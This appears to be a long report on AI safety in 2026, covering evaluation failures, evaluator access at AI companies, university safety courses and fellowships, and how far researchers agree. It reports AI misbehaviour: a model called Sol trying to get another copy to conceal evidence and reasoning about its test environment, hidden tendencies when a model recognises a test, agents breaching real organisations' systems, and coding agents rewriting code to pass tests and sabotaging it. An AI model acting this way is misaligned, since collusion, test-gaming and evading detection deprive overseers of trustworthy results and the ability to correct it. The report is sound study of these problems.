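Some widely used tests contained serious mistakes. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real software bugs, and OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Flawed checks lower scores and prior exposure raises them, but the two effects may not cancel out. Epoch AI's own FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, also had errors, and a corrected edition in June 2026 addressed them in 42% of the problems.

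The agenda reviewers predicted part of this in 2024, when they expected alignment tests with public questions to end up in training data and soon mean very little. A year later the editorial *AI in 2025* described apparent progress as an unknown mixture of real improvement, hidden contamination and tuning for benchmarks. METR keeps some of its tasks private for this reason, but that makes them harder for others to check.

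Evaluators can replace faulty questions, but a model that recognises tests is a harder problem because it can make a sound test misleading. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and the J-space experiments on Claude suggested that a model's harmful tendencies could stay hidden when it recognises a test.

OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol misbehaved during internal use, including attempts to get another copy to conceal the evidence. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. It added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it means that a clean result could reflect either good behaviour or hidden misbehaviour, and a standard test before release cannot distinguish between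 them.

Tests can also cause harm. In 2026 agents under evaluation reached real organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face in July. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, as it explained in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI reports that its documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and grew faster after the Hugging Face incident. Stricter isolation makes a test safer, but probably also easier for a model to recognise.

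### Letting evaluators work inside companies

If a score alone can't show whether a model is safe, evaluators need to see how the company trained and monitored it. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to block conclusions based on private information. OpenAI didn't use its review to change the conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

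In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic acted first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture.

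Other evaluators have less freedom than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit at the lowest level, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks. However, Anthropic created this arrangement voluntarily, whereas a bank can't withdraw its inspectors' access.

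METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the uses and limits of deep access. Between August and October, METR's staff examined internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment's broader secrecy rules let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published its main conclusions freely, but conceded that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than it would have liked. METR and Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to combine the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

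### Decisions that depend on the results

Companies started relying on evaluations before evaluators had agreed on what the results meant. Many have made if-then commitments, promising stronger safeguards if a model reaches a given level of danger. Painter, METR's policy director, describes such policies in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* as a roadmap for keeping safety and security in step with AI progress. OpenAI applied one in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It treated Sol as High risk for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical weapons, but below that level for AI self-improvement, and chose its safeguards accordingly.

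Article 55 of the EU's AI Act also requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. METR's difficulties with Sol suggest that no such protocol yet exists for the most capable agents. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy had already warned that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected them to play, and offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for better benchmarks and related work.

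Demand from companies and governments can lead to better tests, but it can't by itself settle what the results show. In its assessment of Anthropic, for example, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, according to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought this had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. A speed-up of 1.3 times would be modest and one of 3 times alarming, but outsiders can't narrow the range because they can't see the redacted evidence.

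Like interpretability, evaluation therefore lacks an accepted way to settle disputes, though its disputes are easier to state. Evaluators could make some of them testable by recording, before a model's release, how often they expect it to succeed or misbehave in real use. Companies could then publish how often it did. OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks are a start, but they come from the company whose model is being evaluated.

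## Counting university courses and training programmes

Hardly any universities taught AI safety as a regular course in 2022, but at least four did in 2025. Most of these courses each depend on one teacher. Far more people enter the field through short fellowships. These programmes may have trained more people in 2026 than McAleese counted in all of technical AI safety in 2025.

### University courses since 2023

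A course counts here if students earn credit for it, its syllabus is public, and its main subject is alignment or AI safety. This excludes, for example, a course on trustworthy deep learning at Simon Fraser University in Canada, because SFU (2025) lists reward hacking and misspecified goals among the topics the course had no time to cover.

The best evidence about the early years comes from Roger Grosse, who taught an alignment course at the University of Toronto in early 2024. He wrote in *About This Course* (2024) that, to his knowledge, it was only the fifth time a major university had taught the subject as a regular course. All but one of the others were less than six months old.

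Three courses roughly fit that description, although Grosse may have had others in mind. The schedule of the University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* matches the calendar for autumn 2023. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* (2023) describes a course from the same term for students who knew nothing about AI. Princeton University's *AI Safety & Alignment* is undated, but its newest readings are from 2023. The older course may have been Stanford's introduction to AI safety. Its earliest dated schedule is for autumn 2024 (Stanford, 2024), but an undated Stanford page lists it as a spring course.

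Later additions include Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) and UMass's *CS 690S* (2026). The Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* (2026) is a Toronto mathematics course open to students at other universities. It refers to a similar course by Lionel Levine at Cornell. MIT's *AI Alignment* combines computer science with political theory. The Cornell and MIT entries are provisional because their dates and full syllabuses still need checking.

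| Course | First known run | Level and department | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Utah, Human-AI Alignment | Autumn 2023 | Graduate, computer science | Not known |
| Philosophy and the Challenge of the Future | Autumn 2023 | Open to everyone, philosophy | Not known |
| Princeton University, AI Safety & Alignment | 2023 or 2024 | Graduate, open to undergraduates, computer science | Yes, 2025 |
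| Toronto, AI Alignment | Winter 2024 | Graduate, computer science | Apparently not |
| Stanford, Introduction to AI Safety | Autumn 2024 or earlier | Introductory, computer science | Yes, 2025 |
| Harvard, AI Safety | Autumn 2025 | Graduate, computer science | Yes, 2026 |
| UC San Diego, Safety in Generative AI | Autumn 2025 | Graduate, data science | Not known |
| UMass, AI Alignment | Spring 2026 | Graduate, computer science | Not known |
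| Toronto, Mathematics for AI Safety | Autumn 2026 | Graduate, mathematics | Too early to tell |
| MIT, AI Alignment | Not known | Open to all, political science and computing | Not known |
| Cornell, Mathematics for AI Safety | Not known | Not known | Not known |

The list is certainly incomplete. A brief search found no qualifying course at Berkeley, although Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI is there. Cambridge and all countries other than the United States, Britain and Canada have not been checked.

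The count is also a poor basis for a growth rate. It includes two dated runs in 2023, two in 2024, four in 2025 and three in 2026, and Princeton's first run belongs in either 2023 or 2024. Finding two or three missed courses from the early years would remove most of the increase. Grosse's remark that he knew of only one course more than six months old is a better reason to think the change was real.

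Other kinds of teaching fall outside the rule:

- Single lectures, such as Levine's 2023 talk *Math (education) for AI safety* and Grosse's talk on rogue AI in the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series*.
- Student reading groups. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) runs for eight weeks and sets no work between meetings.
- Short university courses that may carry no credit. Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) lasted five days and had Yoshua Bengio and Neel Nanda among its guest lecturers.
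- Courses outside universities. These include one that *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* made public in August 2022, a 75-minute course from Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team*, and a free online version of Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*.
- Degree programmes. None appears here, but finding them would take a separate search.

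### What the syllabuses have in common

Four courses have published schedules detailed enough to compare: Stanford's, Harvard's and Princeton's *COS 598A* from 2025, and UMass's from 2026. The table shows the teaching week in which each topic had a session, leaving out holidays.

| Topic | Stanford | Princeton | Harvard | UMass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7–9 |
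| Jailbreaks and other attacks | 5, 7 | 2 | 3 | 11, 12 |
| Interpretability | 6 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Supervising systems that people struggle to check | 9 | 4 | – | 13 |
| Evaluation | 3, 8 | 9 | – | – |
| Deception or scheming | – | – | 8 | 13 |
| Law and governance | 8 | 10 | 11 | – |
| Economic effects | – | 11 | 9 | – |
| Mental health and emotional reliance | 5 | – | 11 | – |
| Social choice theory | 4 | – | – | – |
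| Monitoring and control | – | 7 | – | – |
| AI that improves itself | – | – | 6 | – |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | – | – | – | 4, 5 |

Only the first three topics appear in all four courses. They are also the most common subjects of safety papers at the big machine-learning conferences, so the courses seem to overlap in the part of the field that has produced the most publishable work. None of the four has a session on agent foundations, though Toronto's mathematics course has a week on agency and decision theory.

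The courses give these topics very different amounts of time. At UMass, 16 of the 24 teaching sessions deal with how a machine can learn what people want, including three on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. The Harvard course covers training in one week and spends other weeks on content policies, military uses and surveillance. The two courses overlap little after the first few topics.

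The reading lists overlap even less. Princeton suggests more than 100 optional works, and only about four of them are also on Harvard's list. Three are papers on training methods: Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, OpenAI's 2022 paper on following instructions, and Anthropic's 2022 paper on constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers using written principles. The fourth is a study of goals that generalise wrongly, the failure illustrated by the maze experiment. The first three were also on Princeton's earlier list, so they are the closest these courses have to standard texts.

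The courses also share some speakers. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who studies attacks on models, gave guest lectures at Stanford, Princeton and Harvard in 2025. Boaz Barak, who teaches the Harvard course, spoke at Princeton the term before his own course began. Some of the similarity between syllabuses may therefore come from a small group of speakers rather than from departments independently reaching the same view of the subject.

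### What a new course shows

A new course shows that one teacher wanted to offer it and enough students were interested, but it is much weaker evidence that the department considers the subject a permanent part of its curriculum. Toronto and Harvard both ran their courses as "topics" in machine learning, a format that lets a professor choose a subject without committing the department to teach it again. Alignment appears only once in the University of Toronto's *Past Courses*, a list of Grosse's teaching, and a year later he was teaching neural networks again.

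Max Lamparth, whom Stanford describes as a postdoctoral fellow, created the Stanford course and was the only regular lecturer in its first dated run. Such posts are temporary, so the course could easily disappear when he leaves. But he kept most of the lectures from 2024 to 2025 and changed mainly the guests, which suggests that the material was becoming stable.

Princeton provides the best evidence that a course can continue under a new teacher. Elad Hazan taught the course first, and Peter Henderson taught it in 2025. Henderson kept much of the course description but asked about "safety risks" where Hazan had asked about "existential and social risks". He also added weeks on legal liability, interacting AI systems and methods of monitoring models, and dropped a section of readings by critics of AI risk.

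Harvard's course attracted the most visible demand. The head teaching assistant reported in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form. Applicants also had to reproduce an experiment on emergent misalignment. According to Harvard's course evaluation (2025), 65 students took the course, and the 35 who rated it overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department.

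But the course was unusually demanding to run, and the teaching assistant thought it relied on staff willing to work long hours and partly on Barak's connections. Students could claim up to about $500 for a final project. Barak also works at OpenAI, which the syllabus lists as a possible conflict of interest, and he admitted in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025) that he found it easier to get speakers from there. The schedule named ten guests, none listed with a university affiliation: four from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, one from Google DeepMind and two from non-profits.

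The course nevertheless returned in autumn 2026. The lectures Barak (2026) has posted include one on AI trajectories with Daniel Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI, and one on economics with Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones. OpenAI's chief economist gave the economics lecture in 2025.

If other universities copied Harvard's seminar, that would be a stronger sign of consolidation than Harvard running it for another year. Toronto's mathematics course links to lecture notes by Grosse, Levine and Barak, so new teachers no longer have to assemble everything themselves. Its planned topics include the J-space, which Anthropic's researchers described only in July 2026. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has offered possible help with the administrative costs of running Harvard's seminar at other universities. If many accept, the number of courses could rise quickly because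 a donor wants more of them, and it would take time to see which ones survive without the money.

### Fellowships and courses outside universities

The field ran its own introductory courses before most universities offered any. BlueDot, a non-profit that began as part of a student-oriented effective altruism group in Cambridge, runs courses in which people read and discuss set material. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (Reynolds, 2023) lists about 80 to 110 minutes of material a week. The topics included misspecified rewards, goals that generalise wrongly, supervision of advanced systems and interpretability. In the last week, participants could choose between governance and agent foundations. University syllabuses still cover mostly the same topics, with more on jailbreaks and on how companies train language models.

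People who want to do research often go on to a fellowship. MATS, one of the best known, pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate was almost as low as Harvard's. Many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

A low acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean a programme picks the best people. The same person can apply to several fellowships, which makes each look more selective. Reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each, and even good methods of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well. Many programmes also leave places unfilled, so applicants aren't always rejected for lack of room.

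The total output is still very large. A spring 2026 estimate put the number of people who would complete research fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500. It relied on a survey of programmes that was unpublished at the time, and it may count some people twice, because a fellow can finish one programme and start another. Another estimate, only a guess, put the number finishing governance and policy fellowships in the mid-hundreds.

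MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. Chris Clay collected figures from several technical and governance programmes and also found about 80%, but gave several reasons to distrust the result. MATS is prestigious and probably places its fellows more easily than a short or remote programme would. Fellows who leave the field may also be less likely to answer a survey.

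If 80% of all fellows stayed in the field, 1,600 to 2,000 would join it from the 2026 fellowships alone, about three times the 604 technical FTEs that McAleese counted in 2025. Even if the true number in 2025 was 1,200, near the top of the range critics suggested, the field would more than double in a year. That is implausible, so the share who stay is probably well below 80% for fellowships as a whole, unless many stay only briefly or work part-time. Even an accurate share would not show how many people entered the field because of a fellowship, since some would have found a job in it anyway.

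### The shortage of mentors

Fellowships have made it easier to find promising beginners but not people to supervise them. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that organisations have so few experienced researchers that they look for juniors who need almost no guidance. Many fellowship graduates still need supervision that these employers can't provide.

A BlueDot study found a greater need for senior researchers. More fellowships for beginners would add to that need, at least in the short run, because each new fellow takes up some of a mentor's time. AI agents may also add to it by taking over routine tasks that used to give juniors experience, while people still have to choose the questions and judge the results.

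Research managers are particularly hard to find. A good manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher, so some people now competing for research posts might do more good by managing others. Universities could also help ease the shortage, because a doctorate provides years of supervision rather than the few months of a typical fellowship, and produces people who can later supervise others. But someone who starts a doctorate in 2026 won't relieve the shortage for several years.

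### The dispute over separation from universities

Teaching and research outside universities can move quickly, but critics think working apart from them has made the field less rigorous. Transformer reports that many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area share homes, offices, friends and partners. They also share donors, including Coefficient Giving, which has provided over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the risks of very powerful AI and is Transformer's main funder. In a community this small, a weak idea can spread because respected people like it, and outsiders may never get a chance to object.

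Some researchers in natural language processing, the older academic study of computers and language, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods because they pay too little attention to ordinary conferences. Another group of researchers has compared studies of scheming in AI systems to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, in which researchers' hopes influenced how they interpreted the evidence. They noted that many papers on scheming came from overlapping groups of authors who already believed that AGI was near. These critics took the risk seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

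Defenders of the separation reply that academic publishing is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time the leading models may have changed. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and some overworked reviewers use a chatbot to write their reviews. Besides being faster, non-profits have more freedom because they don't have to satisfy a company's communications staff. A former OpenAI employee recalled that when people outside the research team commented on papers, most of their comments were about appearances rather than quality.

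Researchers who wanted to study alignment could not always do so at universities. David Krueger, now at the University of Montreal, says that until recently most academics dismissed the subject as very fringe. Government funders still have limited interest in it, so these researchers had good reason to build their own institutions.

This explains why the field developed elsewhere, but it is a weaker argument for avoiding outside review today. Researchers can post a preprint immediately and submit it to a conference later, as most machine-learning researchers do. When Krueger asked people in 2023 why they didn't publish in the usual places, some gave reasons unrelated to speed: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, or they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper.

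The separation has also narrowed since then, as people with no visible link to the field's own organisations or funders now write most of the safety papers at the big conferences. Nobody seems to have measured whether results from universities hold up better than results from elsewhere, so the effect on rigour remains a matter of judgment.

Courses may be one of the easier ways to test whether published safety results hold up. The teaching assistant for Harvard's course thought that many safety papers just try something and report that it worked, and that it would be useful for academics to investigate when such results break down. Students on the course had to recreate a published result and then vary the model, data or prompts. Harvard puts their papers online, so the original researchers can at least learn of a result that didn't hold up. At Princeton, two students attack a paper and two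 defend it, while the rest of the class scores it before and after the debate as conference reviewers would.

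## Checking whether researchers agree more than they did

Safety researchers seem to agree more than they did in 2022 about which methods are worth working on, and testing models is the clearest favourite. They show much less sign of agreeing on what the central problem is, how hard it is, or what result would count as success. The evidence is thin because nobody seems to have asked comparable groups of safety researchers the same questions at two different times.

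### Who answered which questions

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports on 17 interviews conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, what might prevent one, which research would help most, and what mistakes the field had made. The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, so the sample may overstate how divided the field was. It may also understate the division, because everyone interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously and nobody from MIRI was available. Not every topic came up in every interview, so if seven people supported a view, the other ten hadn't necessarily rejected it.

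*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) analysed answers from about 125 alignment researchers, almost all recruited through posts on the forum LessWrong. Respondents rated statements such as "I think that alignment research is on track to solve alignment", then guessed how the rest of the community would answer.

For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers and got answers from 53 between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents used a five-point scale to rate the importance and tractability of the research areas they knew from a list of 105. An area counted as important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage, and as tractable if spending $10 million on it over two years would bring measurable progress.

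The evidence from 2026 is weaker. In July, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to vote on questions that a panel of 14 researchers had already answered. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports the results, including 1,444 votes across 15 polls. CaML wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, and a commenter pointed out that about half the panel mainly studied animals, digital minds or extreme suffering.

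Some surveys of AI researchers in general are much larger. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) had more than 4,000 respondents. But most of them presumably don't work on safety, so the results can't show whether safety researchers have converged.

### What the central problem is

In 2022 Thomas thought that several groups were missing the hard part of the problem. The interviews from 2023 and 2024 show a wider disagreement about what could go wrong. Seven of the 17 people interviewed accepted, to some degree, the scenario in which a capable AI system with the wrong goals takes control of the world, and two rejected it.

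One of the two was Alex Turner, who argued that language models usually understand what people mean from a few words and had not turned out to be "literal genies" that always misinterpret a request. He therefore expected a takeover only if a human asked for one. Nora Belrose put the probability of takeover at about 1% and worried more about a permanent concentration of wealth and power, which she put at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems would be unable to follow social and legal rules, and that people would stop trusting the banks and legal systems that used them.

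These disagreements affect what people want to do. Belrose supported open-source AI because it would let everyone share in the benefits, while another interviewee saw the misuse of open-source models as an existential threat.

By the end of 2025, further evidence on Turner's point was mixed. *AI in 2025* describes coding agents that changed code so that it passed tests it should have failed, and that planned to do so in their written reasoning. An agent like this understands the request and does something else anyway. Turner was right that models wouldn't constantly misread instructions, but that rebuts only one version of the takeover story.

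*AI in 2025* sorts the risks into misuse, misalignment and destabilisation, meaning the combined harm from millions of AI systems acting at once. Belrose, Hadfield and people who fear a takeover could all accept that list and still disagree about which risk matters most. The 2025 agenda review linked most agendas to just three problems, but its compilers made those links themselves, so the links are better evidence of where the work goes than of what researchers believe.

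### How hard it is

Most of the researchers Berg and colleagues surveyed in 2024 thought that alignment research was not on track and that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches poorly. They could have agreed on this for very different reasons.

The respondents also misjudged each other's views. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They also expected others to see safety and capabilities work as incompatible, when most did not. These errors are a good reason to distrust informal accounts of a consensus in the field.

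No later survey repeats the question about being on track. The closest evidence from 2026 is CaML's poll on whether deceptive AI systems will evade interpretability tools. On the forum, 84% agreed. The panel was almost evenly split, with an average of 0.4 on a scale from −5 to 5, and some members said it would depend on how developers trained the model. Evan Hubinger had argued in his interview that interpretability was the only way to rule out deception completely. If he and the forum voters are both right, no method can do so. The forum voters chose to take part and the panel was unusual, so the gap is weak evidence of a split in the field.

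Some optimists and pessimists agree on a narrower point, that current models aren't ready to take over alignment research. Boaz Barak, who thinks alignment is improving, doesn't believe the models are aligned well enough. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, who are more pessimistic, reached a similar conclusion in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* because the agents' mistakes could go unnoticed.

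### Which methods deserve work

The evidence for agreement is strongest here, although each study asked a different question.

| Source | Respondents | Most favoured | Least favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Big Picture AI Safety*, 2023–24 | 17 | Mechanistic interpretability (6 for, 2 against), tests of models' behaviour (4 for) | No ranking |
| Berg and colleagues, 2024 | About 125 | Evaluation and interpretability | Theory |
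| O'Brien and colleagues, 2024–25 | 53 | Forecasting and testing dangerous abilities, monitoring agents | Theory of how neural networks learn |

Evaluation does well in all three surveys. Theory does badly in both surveys that ranked it, and this isn't limited to the general theory of machine learning. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, embedded agency, a branch of agent foundations, came 59th of the 76 areas with enough ratings. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem ARC was working on in 2022, scored 4.25 for importance but 3.25 for tractability.

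The exact ranking means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the area would have dropped to sixth.

How much the raters agreed is more informative. Nine people rated the importance of monitoring AI agents, with an average of 4.67 and a variance of 0.50. The only whole-number ratings that fit these figures are seven 5s, one 4 and one 3. Seven people rated feature and circuit analysis, with an average of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95. Only two sets of ratings fit:

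5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1
5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1

In either case, nobody chose the middle option. Yet experts strongly agreed that "validating and applying interpretability methods" was valuable, even though they were split over one of the main kinds of interpretability research. This matches the dispute over interpretability's aims.

People rated only areas they knew, so high agreement could reflect specialists' enthusiasm for their own subject. But interpretability specialists presumably like their subject too, and they still disagreed about features and circuits. Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey since March 2025, so it is unclear whether agreement on methods has grown further.

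### What would count as success

None of these studies asked directly what result would show that alignment had been solved. *Big Picture AI Safety* came closest by asking people to imagine that the safety community had prevented a catastrophe and to explain how. Eight people mentioned technical solutions, seven regulation, and six a greater concern for safety among AI developers. Two others were unenthusiastic about regulation. Someone who counts a good law as success could disagree with someone waiting for a reliable training method about whether the field had made progress in a given year.

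*How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year* collects comments from researchers at Constellation, a research centre in the San Francisco Bay Area, on what had changed since September 2023. One researcher noticed much more discussion of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Two people can accept this standard form of argument and still disagree about how much evidence it needs.

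### What the Singapore Consensus agrees on

Since 2025, researchers from many countries have also tried to write down what they agree on. A meeting in Singapore in April 2025 led to the first Singapore Consensus, which divided research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute published in July.

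The new edition is based on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and on other recent lists of research priorities. It went to a steering committee of 14 and to everyone attending the conference, and was revised over several rounds of comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They took part as individuals and were not signatories, so the document doesn't commit their employers to anything.

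The contributors agreed on a long list of needed work, including tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested, ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and safeguards that people can't easily remove from models they download. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. The agreement is now broader, but the new area is about preparing society for failures rather than preventing them in the model.

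That competing companies and rival countries could agree on such a list is impressive, but agreeing that a problem deserves research is much easier than agreeing on a solution. Suppose ten researchers all want better ways to detect deception. Five expect simple probes to be enough, and five think a full account of the model's workings is necessary. All ten can endorse the same line in the document, but a funder couldn't learn from it which group to support. The contributors can also add one priority without giving up another, whereas with a fixed budget they would have to choose.

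The organisers aimed to set out points of broad consensus, so the process would tend to understate disagreements. Some unresolved questions are still visible. One priority is "defining clear, operationalizable red lines" for abilities and tendencies that could undermine human control. The contributors agree that such lines should exist, but where to draw them is still a research problem. The glossary also includes a warning that its definitions explain only how the document uses each term, because different authors use the terms differently.

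### A lack of stable consensus

Five months earlier, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) had reported a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" and blamed it on the speed of technological change. Five of the Oxford-led paper's 29 authors also worked on the 2026 Singapore Consensus. They include Stephen Casper, one of the Consensus's lead writers, and Brian Tse, a member of its steering committee.

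The two documents therefore don't come from rival camps, and they are compatible. One lists questions that people want answered, while the other looks at what happens when a company has to act before the answers arrive. Ziosi and colleagues go through the stages of risk management, from setting objectives to reducing the risk, and sort the open problems into three kinds:

- researchers lack scientific or technical consensus
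- AI safety practices conflict with established risk management
- people agree on what to do but fail to do it properly

The last kind helps explain why agreement doesn't guarantee safety. The Singapore document calls the science on AI-generated sexual abuse images comparatively mature. It says the main obstacle is getting people to adopt common standards and safeguards that are hard to remove. More agreement among researchers would do little to fix that.

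Ziosi and colleagues also warn against treating a long list of open problems as a sign of failure. Many problems become visible only after much progress, so an area with few listed problems may be poorly understood. Their paper covers organisations' procedures rather than alignment methods, so it is only indirect evidence about alignment. But a company can't decide whether a risk is acceptable without some idea of what counts as enough evidence of safety, and alignment researchers, too, seem to agree least about that.

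### Claims that later evidence tested

Researchers can also show agreement by changing their minds in response to the same evidence, as with sparse autoencoders. At Constellation in 2024, Neel Nanda called them very promising but said they had not yet conclusively beaten simpler methods in a fair comparison on a real-world task. He had identified the missing evidence before his team at Google DeepMind got negative results and publicly changed its plans. The results settled much of the question for people at DeepMind who wanted practical tools, but not for groups with other aims.

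Sycophancy is now hard to dismiss as an artefact of laboratory tests. In 2023 researchers showed in controlled tests that models would change their answers to agree with a user's stated position, though it was still reasonable to doubt that this would cause much harm in practice. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a model update because it was so sycophantic, according to *AI in 2025*, which also links the problem to several suicides. Researchers still haven't found a complete solution.

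The third example is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broader bad behaviour. The early experiments trained models on deliberately bad examples, which a sensible company would presumably avoid. In late 2025 an Anthropic team found a similar effect in a more realistic setting. A model trained in the company's own coding environments learned to cheat, then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging code to make future cheating easier. Finding the effect under different conditions is often more convincing than an exact repeat, because it shows that the result doesn't depend on one peculiar set-up.

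Three hand-picked examples can't show how often safety results hold up, and failures may be harder to find. One of the anonymous researchers at Constellation had heard rumours of unsuccessful, unpublished experiments on supervising advanced AI. If the rumours are true, the published record makes some methods look more promising than they are, and researchers who rely on it could agree for the wrong reasons.

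### Three explanations for the pattern

Barak's explanation is that alignment is becoming an ordinary empirical science with measurable gains. He wrote in Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. He thinks the field needs many rounds of experiments, rather than one clever idea, to find ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience.

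He is seriously concerned that alignment is not improving fast enough to match the growing stakes, that models still lie and cheat, and that governments aren't ready. His optimism also depends on models not scheming or colluding much, which lets developers use one model to monitor another. He says that if models did start to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard. The incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy to hide evidence make his assumption about scheming and collusion look less secure than it did when he wrote. The graphs are "fake" in that they illustrate his intuitions, so they aren't evidence of a trend.

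Others think the field has grown without converging. *Big Picture AI Safety* found more opposition to the standard views than its interviewer expected, and concluded that the field was more divided than outsiders might infer. A possible reason, from Ziosi and colleagues, is that the technology changes before a consensus can form. The main weakness of this view is that growth can hide convergence. If experienced researchers move closer together while newcomers arrive with different concerns, the field as a whole may look as divided as before.

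A third possibility is that researchers have converged on what they can test on current models and left the harder questions aside. Berg and colleagues suspect that people prefer evaluation and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. They call these approaches "something of a local optimum", meaning better than similar approaches but perhaps not the best overall. Their employer, AE Studio, looks for neglected approaches, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But it fits well with O'Brien and colleagues' results, which show strong agreement about monitoring and evaluation and the most disagreement about how to build AI systems that people can verify.

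O'Brien and colleagues' question about tractability favours work that produces results within two years, which could explain part of this pattern. The time limit can't explain all of it, because the importance ratings had no time limit and experts were just as divided on the importance of verifiable systems.

Researchers may also be sensible to concentrate on what they can test. Two of the 17 interviewees thought researchers should study the dangers of current language models no matter how likely human-level AI was to work differently, because nobody can run experiments on a system that doesn't exist yet. So even if Berg and colleagues are right about what researchers are doing, that doesn't mean researchers should do something else.

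Of the three explanations, convergence on what people can test fits the surveys best, but the survey samples are too small to rule out the other two.

### Evidence that would separate them

A repeated survey would help most. It should cover all four questions, return to the same people after a year or two, and report newcomers separately. If the field is growing without converging, the original respondents' answers should remain as spread out as before. If researchers are converging only on what they can test, those answers should move closer together on methods but not on difficulty or success. Barak's account suggests that answers about difficulty should also move closer together as measurements improve.

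Experiments would have to test whether measured gains carry over to situations the measurements don't cover, because a survey can't show whether researchers are converging on something true. One team could train a hidden aim into a model that is good at recognising tests. A second team, without knowing the aim, would apply the usual alignment methods and predict how the model will behave in situations that appear unmonitored. The first team would then check the prediction, and both would repeat this with more capable models.

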